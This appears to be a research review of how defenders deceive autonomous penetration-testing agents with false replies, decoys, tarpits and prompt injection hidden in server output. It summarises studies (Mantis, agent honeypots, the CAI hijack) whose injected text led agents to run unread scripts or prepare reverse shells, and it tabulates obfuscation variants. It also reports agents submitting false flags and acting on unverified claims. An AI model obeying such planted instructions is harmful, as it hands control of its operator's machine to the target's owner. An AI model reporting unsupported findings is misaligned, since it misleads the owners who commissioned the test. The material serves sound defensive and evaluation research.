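# Deceptive Target Responses Against Autonomous Penetration-Testing Agents

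## How a penetration-testing agent uses what its target returns

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find the weaknesses that a real intruder could use. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines the practice as an attempt to breach some or all of a system's security using "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The work takes skill and time, and *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry survey that put the average test at 80 hours.

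A penetration-testing agent is a language model with tools that looks for vulnerabilities, exploits them and reports them with little or no human help. Some agents work for the owner of the system they attack, and others work for intruders. In both cases, nearly all the agent's information comes from that system, the target, as web pages, error messages, files and command output. Whoever controls the target can falsify it. A deceptive response is anything the target returns that its controller intends to give the agent a false belief or make it act against its task. A native response is what the target would have returned without interference.

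Automated attack planning is older than language models. In the early systems that Shen and colleagues review, designers modelled an attack as a path through a graph and assumed that the whole graph was available to the planner from the start. Later models allowed for uncertainty but still only planned attacks and did not carry them out. The first tools built on language models left many decisions to a person. In the original PentestGPT, for example, a human chose which branch of the task list to pursue. *Rouxii* (2026) describes the later move to agents that run an attack from end to end. When nobody reviews the intermediate steps, a misleading reply from the target can directly affect the agent's next action.

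### One login page, step by step

NIST, the US standards institute, divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*. The attack phase loops back to discovery, because each foothold gives the testers more to explore. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) uses the same four phases to describe autonomous agents.

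*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop built for practice. It is vulnerable to SQL injection because it inserts whatever a visitor types into a database query, so a visitor who types database commands can change what the query does. The table below illustrates the loop on a login page, following the order of work in the paper's prompt. The reply to the injection attempt is the one Juice Shop natively returns, and the rest is simplified. "Belief" means only the statement about the target that the agent assumes in its next step.

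| Phase | Action | Native response | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The agent reads its brief: one web address, a limit of 40 tool calls | None yet | A login form is worth an early test |
| Discovery | It opens the site and submits an invented email and password | A login form, then a refusal (status 401) | The form works, and an ordinary failure looks like this |
| Attack | It submits an email that contains database syntax | Acceptance (status 200) and a login token | The database ran the input as part of its query |
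| Attack | It requests a members' page with the token, then without it | The page, then a refusal | The token gives real access |
| Reporting | It writes up the requests and the replies | None | The login has an SQL injection flaw |

The agent uses the reply to the injection attempt to choose its next action, since a token gives it something to try on the members' page. It also uses the reply as evidence for the finding, the claim in the final report that a particular vulnerability exists. Chen and colleagues point out that the same agent chooses the probes and decides what the replies prove. If the target had answered the injection attempt with the ordinary refusal, the agent would have had a reason to leave the form alone and nothing to put in its report, even though the vulnerability would still exist.

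Penetration testers give this kind of evidence a lot of weight. A vulnerability scanner checks only whether a flaw might exist, whereas a penetration tester exploits the flaw to confirm it, which is why NIST treats a successful attack as verification. In their prompt, Chen and colleagues tell the agent to treat error messages, banners and documentation as low-confidence evidence until something corroborates them, and to compare results with those of an ordinary request wherever that makes sense. The agent can use a second page, a repeat request or the contents of a token as corroboration, but these all come from the same target, so it can follow the rules exactly and still be relying on a single source.

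Traces of the target's replies also stay in the model's context, the text it works from, after the step that produced them. The exploitation stage draws on details that the agent gathered during discovery. Shen and colleagues found in 2025 that models with short contexts forgot such details and repeated scans they had already run. Longer memory fixes this problem but also preserves false observations. According to *Rouxii*, a fabricated observation enters the agent's reasoning context, and later decisions then rely on it. Researchers therefore often study the agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its actions and the responses it saw, as well as its final report.

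### Harnesses and budgets

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the software around the model: the prompt, tools, memory, permissions and stopping rules. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) treats the model and the harness behind an attack as separate things for a defender to identify. The distinction matters for deception because some protections are part of the model and others are part of the harness. For example, a model may refuse a suspicious request, while a harness may keep the agent's passwords where the model's tools cannot reach them.

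Chen and colleagues ran all five models through the same harness, Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code. They gave it a penetration-testing prompt, a command shell and tools for reading, writing and searching files. They told the agent in the prompt to treat everything the target returned as untrusted evidence and not to hand work to other agents.

Most harnesses also limit an agent's tool calls, its running time, or both. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as one shell command, and an agent that runs out of calls must stop with whatever it has. The login tests allowed 40 calls and 2,400 seconds. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allowed 200 calls per run. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) instead set a nominal time limit for its runs with the attack framework ARTEX, which was 1,200 seconds per task, or 1,500 seconds when a defence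 was in place. These limits make runs comparable, but they also mean that "the agent found nothing" is only a claim about what it found within the limit. Defenders can use the limits too, because each call the agent makes to something fake leaves one fewer for the real system.

Four public agents recur in the experiments. PentestGPT now has an autonomous release, which Wang and colleagues used for the AgentSnare tests. CAI comes from Alias Robotics. Strix divides the work among several cooperating agents. Claude Code is usually given a penetration-testing prompt. The AgentTrap experiment covered these four agents and four others. The repositories for all eight averaged over 28,000 GitHub stars, which suggests interest in them extends beyond research labs.

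### Who controls what

A threat model specifies what each side can see and change. In Wang and colleagues' threat model for AgentSnare, the attacker controls the agent's planner, memory, tools and stopping rule. The agent may ignore anything that looks planted and may switch between real and fake systems any number of times.

The defender is whoever controls what the target returns, whatever the motive. In Wang and colleagues' AgentTrap threat model, the defender can watch the agent's requests and choose the replies, but cannot access the agent's internal state, its prompt or the machine it runs on. The agent sees only what the target exposes and cannot read the target's source code, configuration or server logs.

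The defender knows more about the application than the attacker does. Roh and colleagues let their defender read the code and settings in advance and experiment on a staging copy, but did not describe the flaw to it. They gave their attacker a web address and a list of acceptable results, and it had to discover the application, the flaw and any credentials for itself. They did not tell the attacker whether a honeypot was present, but they did ask it to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts.

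Threat models differ on how far the defender may interfere with the real application. In AgentSnare, the defender may add fake material around the application but must leave its normal functions and the vulnerable path unchanged. Chen and colleagues let the target carry out every request and changed selected replies on the way back. Roh and colleagues sent each client they had identified as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application. A result from one of these setups may not hold in another.

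The defender cannot edit the agent's prompt, but the model reads the defender's text in the same context as the prompt, which weakens the boundary between the two sides. The defender may also be able to reach the agent's machine through the agent. The AgentTrap threat model assumes an agent that works without a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running commands) and has enough privileges to run programs and contact outside services. Such an agent can send the target any file it can read on its own machine.

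### Decoys, honeypots and prompt injection

A decoy is a fake file, credential, service or host that a defender plants to attract an attacker. Some decoys also serve as alarms. Roh and colleagues use "honeytoken" to mean a fake password or key whose later use identifies whoever picked it up, because no legitimate user has reason to try it. A honeypot is a whole decoy system that lets the defender watch, delay or divert the attacker, and a honeynet is a network of honeypots.

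Defenders used honeypots long before language models, and traditionally their main worry was realism. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) explains that a fixed attack script may keep working on a fake host once it has selected one, while an agent can respond to signs of deception by moving on. Deciding how to divide a limited budget among hosts therefore becomes part of the attack. An agent that misses the signs may still use a large share of its calls on hosts that contain nothing.

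Prompt injection is text placed in data that a model reads, to make the model obey it as an instruction. Unlike a fake password, which misleads an agent about the target, an injected instruction is meant to give the agent a new task. *Say Shibboleth* dates honeypots built for language-model attackers to late 2024. Reworr and Volkov used injected text to make an attacking agent reveal itself, while Pasquini and colleagues, working at the same time, used it to make the agent sabotage its own attack.

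### What agents achieve against an undefended target

Judging a defence requires knowing how often the attacker succeeds without it. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent reaches its goal on the real target. In the AgentTrap test, the goal was to retrieve a planted string through an SQL injection flaw. With no defence in place, the eight public agents, each run three times with each of two models, succeeded in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%). However, the test covered only one flaw in one sandboxed application, and the flaw was evidently not hard to exploit.

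CVE-Bench, a more demanding benchmark, rebuilds real web vulnerabilities from the public CVE catalogue as working targets. Its automatic grader checks for eight kinds of damage, such as reading a secret file or logging in as the administrator. Roh and colleagues gave each attacker one attempt per task. With no defence in place, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of the 40 critical targets. ARTEX, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compromised 20 of the same 40 and 15 of 20 new targets that the researchers built for the study.

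Other experiments use pass@3, which counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. This gives higher scores than a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, so an agent that succeeds 30% of the time scores about 66%. In the AgentSnare tests, Wang and colleagues paired four models with 15 CVE-Bench tasks, and without a defence the agents solved 29 of the 60 pairs at pass@3. Results varied widely by model: Claude Opus 4.6 solved 13 tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 11, GPT-5.4 solved three and MiniMax M3 solved two. Because MiniMax M3 failed 13 of the 15 tasks without a defence, testing a defence against it can show little about whether the defence works.

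An agent that can break into a target may still fail to report the break-in properly. Chen and colleagues counted a run as a success only if it met their standard of "grounded verification", which requires that the agent reported the flaw, the trajectory supported the report, and the evidence from the target was real. Even when all responses were native, their five models met this standard in just 44% of the SQL injection runs. All these rates may understate what a current agent can do, because none of these tests used as attackers the newer models that Wang and colleagues list prices for, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

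### Two reasons to study deception

Intruders have begun to use the same tools. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked group that used Strix and another agent tool, Hexstrike, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. ARTEX appeared as open-source software in July 2026. Roh and colleagues report that both criminals and spies were using it by late August, and that some gained privileged access within hours. According to a trade-press report, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), another group's agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. A defender may not be able to repair a flaw that fast, but can use deception to protect the system in the meantime. A defender with that purpose does not mind if the agent reports false findings.

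A misled agent is a serious problem for an owner who commissions a test, because the owner uses the report to decide what to repair. Decoys that a company installed against intruders will also respond to the tester, and an intruder who already controls part of the system can alter what it returns. Chen and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent can still reach a conclusion grounded in evidence when the flaw is unchanged and only the replies are different. If misleading replies make an agent give up on a vulnerable login page, the defender gains time when the agent is working for an intruder, but when the owner commissioned the test, the report wrongly assures them that the page is safe.

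## How a false response affects the plan, the evidence and the report

If the defender answers the injection attempt on the Juice Shop login page with an ordinary refusal instead of a login token, the agent has a false observation that can affect the rest of the run.

Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) express this dependence in symbols in *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*. After *i* steps, the agent's history is *h*ᵢ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ), where each *a* is an action and each *o* is what the agent observed afterwards. The agent chooses its next action based on the task *q* and that history, so *a*ᵢ₊₁ ~ π(*q*, *h*ᵢ), where π is the agent's way of choosing. A false third observation is therefore part of the input to the fourth action, and also to the fortieth unless the harness has dropped or shortened the record by then.

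### From a reply to a written claim

The false refusal first changes what the agent assumes about the target. The agent had supposed that the form might be open to SQL injection, and the refusal is evidence against that. If the agent then rules out SQL injection, it has rejected a real flaw. A defender can also cause the opposite error by making a safe form return a fake token, which may lead the agent to confirm a flaw that does not exist.

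The agent then chooses its next action based on this belief, so one reply can redirect a long series of actions. After the refusal, the agent might turn to the shop's file uploads instead. The agent would struggle to recognise this detour because each step makes sense if the refusal was genuine.

A detour also uses up calls from the agent's budget, and the agent does not get them back if it later discovers the mistake. Some agents never move on to anything new. They stall, meaning that they keep making calls or wait for a reply without getting closer to their goal.

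Memory can make the error harder to correct. Long runs produce a lot of text, so many harnesses compress the earlier steps into a summary. A summary that reads "login form not vulnerable" leaves out the exact input, the reply and the number of attempts, which the agent would need to question the conclusion later.

A false response can affect the agent's decision about whether to stop. A false refusal removes a promising lead, so stopping looks more reasonable. A fake success can end the run early because the agent appears to have reached its goal.

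If three injection attempts on the login form return refusals, the agent can accurately report those refusals, but they don't support the claim that the form is not vulnerable to SQL injection. Even a careful agent can be wrong if it reports a flaw because it received a fake token. Its trajectory supports the claim, but the evidence in the trajectory is false. Neither claim would count as grounded verification.

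The agent can recover at any of these points. It may test for the same flaw in another way, detect a contradiction between two replies, or mark a result as doubtful in the report.

### Where each kind of deception acts

Researchers have built deceptive responses that act at different points along this path. Mantis, the defensive system in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), places instructions in the replies that an attacking agent reads. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how hidden instructions on a web page can make an agent leak sensitive data. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) combines 15 techniques in a tool called CHeaT. Some hide sensitive material through misdirection, others plant tokens that identify an agent, and others stall or crash it. The techniques target weaknesses of language models, such as their biases, limited memory and problems with tokenisation,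 the step that splits text into the units a model processes.

Wang and colleagues' AgentSnare system builds decoys during the attack to fit the agent's current probe and everything the agent has already seen. Chen and colleagues alter real evidence, as in the login example.

| Class | What the defender changes | Step it affects | What the defender gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Adds text that the model may obey as a command | Choice of next action | The agent abandons or sabotages its attack, or reveals itself |
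| Requests for secrets | Adds an instruction or a plausible task step that calls for private data | Choice of next action | Keys, files or settings from the attacker's machine |
| Fixed decoys | Plants fake credentials, files or services in advance | Belief, then next action | An alarm when the agent uses one, and extra time |
| Endless or costly paths | Adds links or tasks that loop, multiply or produce huge outputs | Budget and the decision to stop | Fewer calls against the real system |
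| Text that exploits how models read | Adds or rewrites text to trigger biases, overload memory or disrupt tokenisation | Belief and memory | The agent overlooks, misreads or loses real information |
| Adaptive decoy systems | Generates fake material that fits the agent's earlier steps | Belief, plan and memory, over many steps | A longer diversion with fewer contradictions |
| Concealed or altered real evidence | Replaces native replies that would prove a flaw | Belief and written claim | The agent does not confirm or report a real flaw |

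These classes overlap. For example, a decoy file can contain a hidden instruction, and an adaptive system can produce an endless path. Wang and colleagues' AgentTrap paper criticises earlier defences against language-model attackers for relying mostly on material that the defender prepares in advance, which limits how well those defences can follow an attack as it develops.

A defence against one class may not work against another. *Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that an attacker can manipulate an agent with false or misleading information, without injecting instructions. Defences that look for hidden commands will miss such attacks. The false refusal from the login page contains no command and is worded exactly like a genuine refusal, so an agent would need other evidence to discover the deception.

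### Why repeating a test may not help

An agent that doubts a refusal can repeat the test, but whether this helps depends on why the test failed. Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows this.

Suppose that the agent starts with a 50% probability that a flaw exists. On an honest target, each test detects a real flaw 90% of the time, independently of the other tests, and never gives a false positive. By Bayes' rule, one failed test leaves this probability that the flaw exists:

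(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

A second failure reduces it to about 1%. An agent that writes the flaw off at this point will rarely be wrong.

Now suppose that there is a 50% chance that the target always hides proof of the flaw. If the flaw exists, a test fails with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. One failed test then leaves a much higher probability:

(0.5 × 0.55) / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 35%

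| Failed tests in a row | Target is certainly honest | 50% chance that the target always hides proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One | 9% | 35% |
| Two | 1% | 34% |
| Very many | Close to 0% | Close to 33% |

Each failed test makes it less likely that an honest target has a flaw that the tests missed. But the agent can't use failed tests to distinguish a target that hides a flaw from one that has none, because every test fails against both. The probability of a flaw therefore never drops below 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5), or 33%. Even if there were only a 10% chance that the target always hides proof, the probability would never drop below 9%, so an unlimited number of refusals would be no stronger evidence than one refusal from an honest target.

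Repeating a test through the same channel cannot resolve the uncertainty. A test through a channel the defender does not control would help much more. If that test had the same 90% detection rate and also failed, the probability would fall from 35% to about 5%.

Fake successes cause a similar problem. If there is a 50% chance that the target always returns fake proof, one successful test raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to only 66%. Under the same assumptions, a successful test on an honest target would raise that probability to 100%.

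### How readily agents act on false evidence

The arithmetic describes an agent that allows for deception. Sheng and colleagues tested whether real agents do anything similar in routine software and operations work. They looked for what they call an evidence-grounding defect, in which an agent acts on a claim from its environment alone, without checking it against current evidence available to it, and does the wrong thing as a result.

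Each test case in the EnvTrustBench benchmark has a correct path, a false path and at least one way to tell them apart. In one case, the agent has to choose the current address for an export job. The job request and the registry both identify the right address, but according to an old note, this address failed a check and an outdated one works reliably. The agent fails if it writes down the outdated address. The agent's instructions describe an ordinary task and do not mention what it should verify.

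The team turned 11 scenarios into 55 cases and ran each case five times on 14 combinations of model and harness. The agents took the false path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs (83.3%). The rate ranged from 55.3% for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 96.4% for the OpenClaw harness with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Even the best combination was inconsistent across scenarios. It never took the false path in the scenario about a database migration. Sheng and colleagues found that the agent had read a downloaded helper file, recognised that running it would overwrite the migration decision, and checked the current records before writing anything. However, the same combination took the false path every time in two other scenarios, one about choosing a login integration and the other about choosing a source of billing data.

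The model appeared to matter more than the harness. Three harnesses that ran the same three models had average failure rates between 85.3% and 90.1%, while the averages for individual models ranged from 55.3% to 95.4%. The comparison between models is rougher because not every model ran in every harness.

The researchers also read the source code of four open-source harnesses. All four could restrict which actions the agent carried out, for example by requiring approval for shell commands, but none could force it to verify a claim before relying on it. These restrictions would not help with the false refusal, because the agent is permitted to move on to another page whether or not its reason for doing so is true.

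Sheng and colleagues designed the cases as stress tests and used the results of each round to guide the next, so the 83.3% figure does not estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. Agents could fail more or less often in penetration testing. A penetration-testing prompt can warn the agent not to trust the target, which should help, but the target may control every source the agent can reach, whereas EnvTrustBench always leaves the agent a reliable way to check.

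Gathering more information does not always prevent the error. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that agents may retrieve relevant information and still act without decisive evidence for the action.

### False content and looping paths

False content can mislead an agent, and false links can waste its budget whatever it believes. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately across more than 11,000 runs. They used POTEMKIN, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return.

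In the content tests, the agent judged whether claims were true after a search returned ten passages, which could include planted ones. With no planted passages, the five original models gave the wrong verdict 7.9% of the time. One planted passage raised this to 40.2%, three to 55.8%, and five only slightly further, to 57.9%. These figures exclude runs in which the agent declined to give a verdict.

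Plain, neutral passages misled the agents in 54.8% of cases, compared with 42.4% for formal passages full of citations and 36.9% for passages that sounded like rumours. If the same holds for penetration testing, a defender may mislead an agent more often with a standard error message than with an elaborate story.

In the link tests, the agent followed references through a network of real academic papers, to which the researchers had added fake papers that cited one another in a loop. The agent had ten tool calls per task and entered the loop in 59.1% of runs. Once inside, most models spent 44% to 73% of their steps through the network on fake papers, and the length of the loop made little difference. Obvious fakes still attracted the agent in 26.4% of runs, compared with 55.4% for convincing ones.

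A low entry rate did not always mean a model was robust. Llama-3-70B entered the loop in only 5.6% of runs, but it both opened a paper and followed a reference in just eight of 450 runs, and it entered the loop in seven of those eight. A weak penetration-testing agent could likewise look robust because it never gets far enough to encounter the decoys.

Zhan and colleagues repeated the tests on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When half the passages were planted, the newer models averaged 42.5% wrong verdicts, down from 58.4% for the original group. They also wasted a smaller share of their steps on fake papers, 35.9% on average. They still entered the loop in 72.7% of runs, which matches the average for the four original models that used their tools regularly.

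The researchers conclude that resistance to false content barely predicts resistance to loops. A statistical model trained on one kind of failure scored 0.55 and 0.58 when used to predict the other, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had the lowest rate of wrong verdicts (26.3%) but still entered the loop in 58% of runs.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. The newer results do not support this, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the two lowest failure rates on both tests. The experiments covered only citation tasks with short budgets, so the exact rates may not apply to an agent that explores a web application for hundreds of calls.

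### Errors on honest targets

Penetration-testing agents make the same kinds of mistake when nobody is deceiving them. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two general coding agents on practice challenges. To solve a challenge, an agent had to retrieve a flag, a secret string that proves it has broken in. More than 15 researchers then spent four months reviewing over 1,500 logs.

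Several systems submitted false flags. In one challenge, three systems decoded a string on the home page into a joke phrase in curly brackets and submitted it as the flag without exploiting anything. Peng and colleagues say in their introduction that eight of the 13 systems reported false flags on at least one challenge, but their detailed table lists only six, across 28 combinations of system and challenge. Stronger models did not remove the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 replaced the original model in two of the systems, each produced a false flag on the same home-page challenge.

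In some cases the harness was at fault. One system searched the model's output for anything that looked like a flag, found a placeholder the model had written, and ended the run, even though the model had not treated the placeholder as the answer.

A false success can also hide a real one. A system called SickHackShark solved the difficult part of a challenge by combining a file upload with a second flaw. It had uploaded a test string in the format of a flag, and when the target displayed that string, the system mistook it for the real flag. It therefore failed the challenge even though its attack worked.

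Other runs show how an early mistake can spread. A system called LuaN1ao worked out that it needed to combine two flaws, but its attack failed because it had misidentified a Python application as PHP while gathering information. In a challenge built around a known flaw in the Apache web server, in five of 30 runs, the agent found the exact version number but did not connect it to the flaw and continued along other paths.

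Some stalls had purely technical causes. A system called VulnBot tried to run a program that was not installed, and the operating system displayed a prompt offering to install it. The harness had no way to answer, so the run hung. In another challenge, a single tool result exceeded the model's context limit and crashed the session. A defender could cause the same kind of crash by returning very long replies.

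Agents also draw unsupported conclusions in work that involves no attack. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gave an agent 480 tasks based on public records, such as deciding whether a vulnerability report was ready for investigation. The agent could see the requirements each record had to meet but still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of the tasks.

An agent can make mistakes even when all of the target's replies are unaltered, so a wrong report about a deceptive target is weak evidence that the deception caused the error. To measure the effect of deception, researchers also need to know the same agent's error rate without it, which is why Chen and colleagues pair each altered run with an unaltered one.

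## Instructions and requests hidden in responses

Some deceptive responses give the agent something to do, unlike the false refusal on the Juice Shop login page. The text may be an instruction, such as an order to run a program, or a request that looks like part of the attack, such as a form that requires a password. Some defenders have used this text to try to make the agent abandon its attack or waste its budget. Others have used it to try to make the agent harm its own operator, for example by giving the defender access to the operator's machine.

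### Why a model may obey a server's reply

*Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024) compares prompt injection to SQL injection because in both cases a system mixes instructions with data that it has not properly checked. An instruction in a target's reply can therefore look much like one from the operator.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, trace the problem to attention, the calculation that sets how much each piece of text in the context influences what the model writes next:

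Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

The model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers that form the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*. The model scores a token's query against the key of each token in its context, then divides the scores by √*d*ₖ, where *d*ₖ is the length of a key, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values. The formula doesn't directly depend on who supplied a token, so words from a hostile server can get as much weight as words from the operator.

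Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning conclude that the weakness is built into current models, but the formula supports a narrower conclusion. Harnesses usually label text by its source, and the labels are tokens too, so developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions that follow a label for tool output. The model then tends to ignore such instructions, but nothing guarantees that it will. How often it obeys them depends on the model and the wording, so experiments are needed to measure it.

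### Mantis

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese introduced Mantis in October 2024 in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*. They assumed a defender who does not know which flaw the attacker will use, which model runs the agent or what the agent's goal is. Mantis therefore leaves the real services unchanged and runs fake ones beside them. The two main decoys were a file server that accepted anonymous logins and a web login page with an SQL injection flaw. The login page displayed a database error from the start to suggest that an injection might work.

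Mantis acts against an agent only after the agent breaks into a decoy. A component called the injection manager then writes an instruction and adds it to the decoy's next reply. Waiting helps because anyone who exploits a decoy is probably attacking the system, and because the researchers noticed that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. Their best wording used that progress by presenting the instruction as the last step of the break-in, which worked better than the traditional order to ignore all previous instructions. They hid the text from human visitors with terminal formatting codes and web-page comments. An agent still sees the text because it reads the raw output.

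In its passive mode, Mantis sends the agent into a "tarpit", a fake file system that generates new folders whenever the agent opens one. The folders have tempting names, such as those of database backups, and each listing repeats the instruction to keep searching. In the tests, no agent turned back once inside. The defender can also put thousands of folders in each listing, which raises the attacker's bill because model providers charge by the amount of text. The extra cost depended on the harness. One agent reinserted recent outputs into every prompt, so the attacker was charged for them repeatedly, while another summarised them and a third cut them off at a fixed length.

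The active mode is meant to open a reverse shell, a connection from the agent's machine that gives the defender a command line on it. A plain instruction to open one was unreliable because models often recognise the command as malicious. The researchers had more success when they told the agent to download and run a script without reading it first.

Mantis was tested on three agents: AutoPenAgent, HackingBuddyGPT and an automated version of PentestGPT built for the study. The main tests used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and further tests with the PentestGPT version used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The targets were three practice machines rated "very easy", and each agent had 30 rounds to capture a flag. The defender won only if the agent failed to capture the flag and Mantis either obtained a working reverse shell or kept the agent in the tarpit until its rounds ran out.

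Without Mantis, the agents captured the flag in 134 of 150 runs. The researchers report that with Mantis, the defender won about 95.4% of the time and the attackers succeeded in less than 3% of runs. The file server was the more reliable decoy because an agent needed only an anonymous login to exploit it, which often took fewer rounds than finding the real flaw. The fake login page was harder to exploit, and agents sometimes got the injection it required wrong, moved on to a real service and never received the hidden instruction.

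Mantis had plenty of attacks to prevent on the easy machines. On two harder machines, the agent fell for the trap every time, but it had also failed all ten attempts without Mantis. The more important limitation is that the researchers tested 2024 models in agents that were not specially prepared for the trap. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about Mantis could tell an agent to avoid its decoys or filter out its usual phrases. They think this would still help the defender, because a person would again have to do work that the attacker had hoped to automate.

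### Using injection to find AI attackers

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used injected instructions to measure how often AI agents attack real systems. They modified a honeypot that imitates a server with SSH, a standard service for remote login. They placed instructions in its welcome message, some files and the output of common commands.

The honeypot has to distinguish agents from ordinary attack software and from people. Ordinary attack software replies quickly but cannot follow an unexpected instruction in plain English, while a person can follow it but needs several seconds to read it and type a reply. An attacker that obeys quickly is therefore probably an agent. In the researchers' tests, agents using GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

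The honeypot first sends a request for a small, harmless action. It sends a second request, for the attacker's original instructions, only if the attacker complies with the first. Those instructions would reveal what the operator wanted. The researchers chose this order because agents in tests complied less often with injected requests for their prompt.

Palisade Research's honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and eight potential AI agents over about three months. By December 2025, the project's dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed totals of 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents. Only three of the 14 also passed the speed test. The dashboard appears to count attempts rather than separate agents, because the 14 cases came from seven internet addresses, three of which accounted for ten cases. At least one early case was probably a person, since the commands often came more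 than ten seconds apart.

These numbers cannot show how common AI attackers are. The honeypot recognises an agent only if it obeys the injected text, so a more resistant agent looks like ordinary attack software. A model that reasons at length before each command could also be too slow to pass a speed test based on GPT-4o. Reworr and Volkov add that they watched only public SSH servers and may have missed attackers who choose more valuable targets.

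Anthropic detected at least one such campaign by other means in September 2025. A group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and automated 80% to 90% of the work (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon et al., 2026). Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that policymakers have no solid basis for judging the scale of the threat. They recommend public funding for honeypots built for agents and urge existing honeypot operators to start collecting data on agents.

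### Appeals, commands and bait

Heckel's work, a Cambridge master's thesis supervised by Adrian Weller, also appeared online in October 2024. It compared three kinds of text that a defender might show an attacking agent. The honeypot was an SSH server that nobody could log in to. Its only bait was its banner, the line of text a service uses to identify itself. Agents collect banners when they scan a network, so they read the text before they attack anything.

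One banner asked the agent to stop and warned it that its behaviour was malicious. Another gave it a direct command. The third advertised a non-existent flaw and pointed to a script that supposedly exploited it but would actually open the agent's own machine to outside control. Heckel tried each banner three times on each of Llama 3 405B, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o, then repeated the tests after warning the agents that scan results might contain a prompt injection. The table adds up the results for the three models.

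| Text in the banner | Successes without a warning | Successes with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to stop | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Direct command | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Fake exploit | 6.5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The half point comes from Heckel's own scoring. The appeals failed because the agents noticed an odd banner and turned to another service. Heckel compares the agents to unskilled hackers who will run almost any code they find online, and concludes that defenders should exploit that willingness rather than try to trigger a model's safety training.

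For GPT-4o, the warning stopped all three direct commands but none of the three fake exploits. Mantis had also worked better when its instruction pointed to a script. In both cases, the agent could treat the defender's text as part of its job. With three runs per combination, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance alone.

Llama 3 often didn't run the fake exploit because it ran out of steps after downloading and examining the script. Heckel scored these runs as failures for the defender because the script never ran. A defender who only wants to delay an attack might count them as successes, since the agent used up its steps on a fake.

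Heckel also points out that a harness can prevent the injection from reaching the model. If a fixed program scans the network and the model takes over only after the break-in, text in a banner may have no effect. Each step that reformats the results may also make an instruction less likely to survive.

### How a web page took over a security agent

Whoever controls a target can use the same techniques against a legitimate tester. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning demonstrated this on CAI, which is made by Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. Rynning discovered and reported the flaw.

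The agent first requested a web server's headers, which were unremarkable, and then fetched the page. The page contained text styled as a system message, which claimed there was a vulnerability and supplied an encoded command to exploit it. The agent reported this text as a vulnerability it had found. It decoded the command, which would have opened a reverse shell to the server's owner, and prepared to run it anyway. The researchers intercepted the command at that point, less than 20 seconds after the agent first contacted the server.

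CAI had already wrapped the server's reply in markers meant to make the model treat it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning argue that the markers made things worse because the model read them as a sign that the content was trustworthy. The demonstration shows that the markers failed, but showing that they increased the risk would require a comparison with unmarked replies.

The researchers then tested 14 variants of the attack, ten times each, against CAI without its safeguards.

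| How the page presented the command | Successes |
|---|---|
| As a direct instruction | 20 of 20 |
| In encoded form | 39 of 40 |
| Split into variables for the agent to reassemble | 19 of 20 |
| As a script to write first and run later | 18 of 20 |
| Disguised with look-alike characters | 17 of 20 |
| Launched through the Python language | 8 of 10 |
| Inside comments or documentation | 7 of 10 |

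Overall, 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded (91.4%). The paper also claims a 100% success rate, but only in the sense that each of the 14 variants worked at least once. After Alias Robotics added several layers of protection, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. Some of those layers look for patterns the researchers had seen in these attacks, so they may work less well against new wording.

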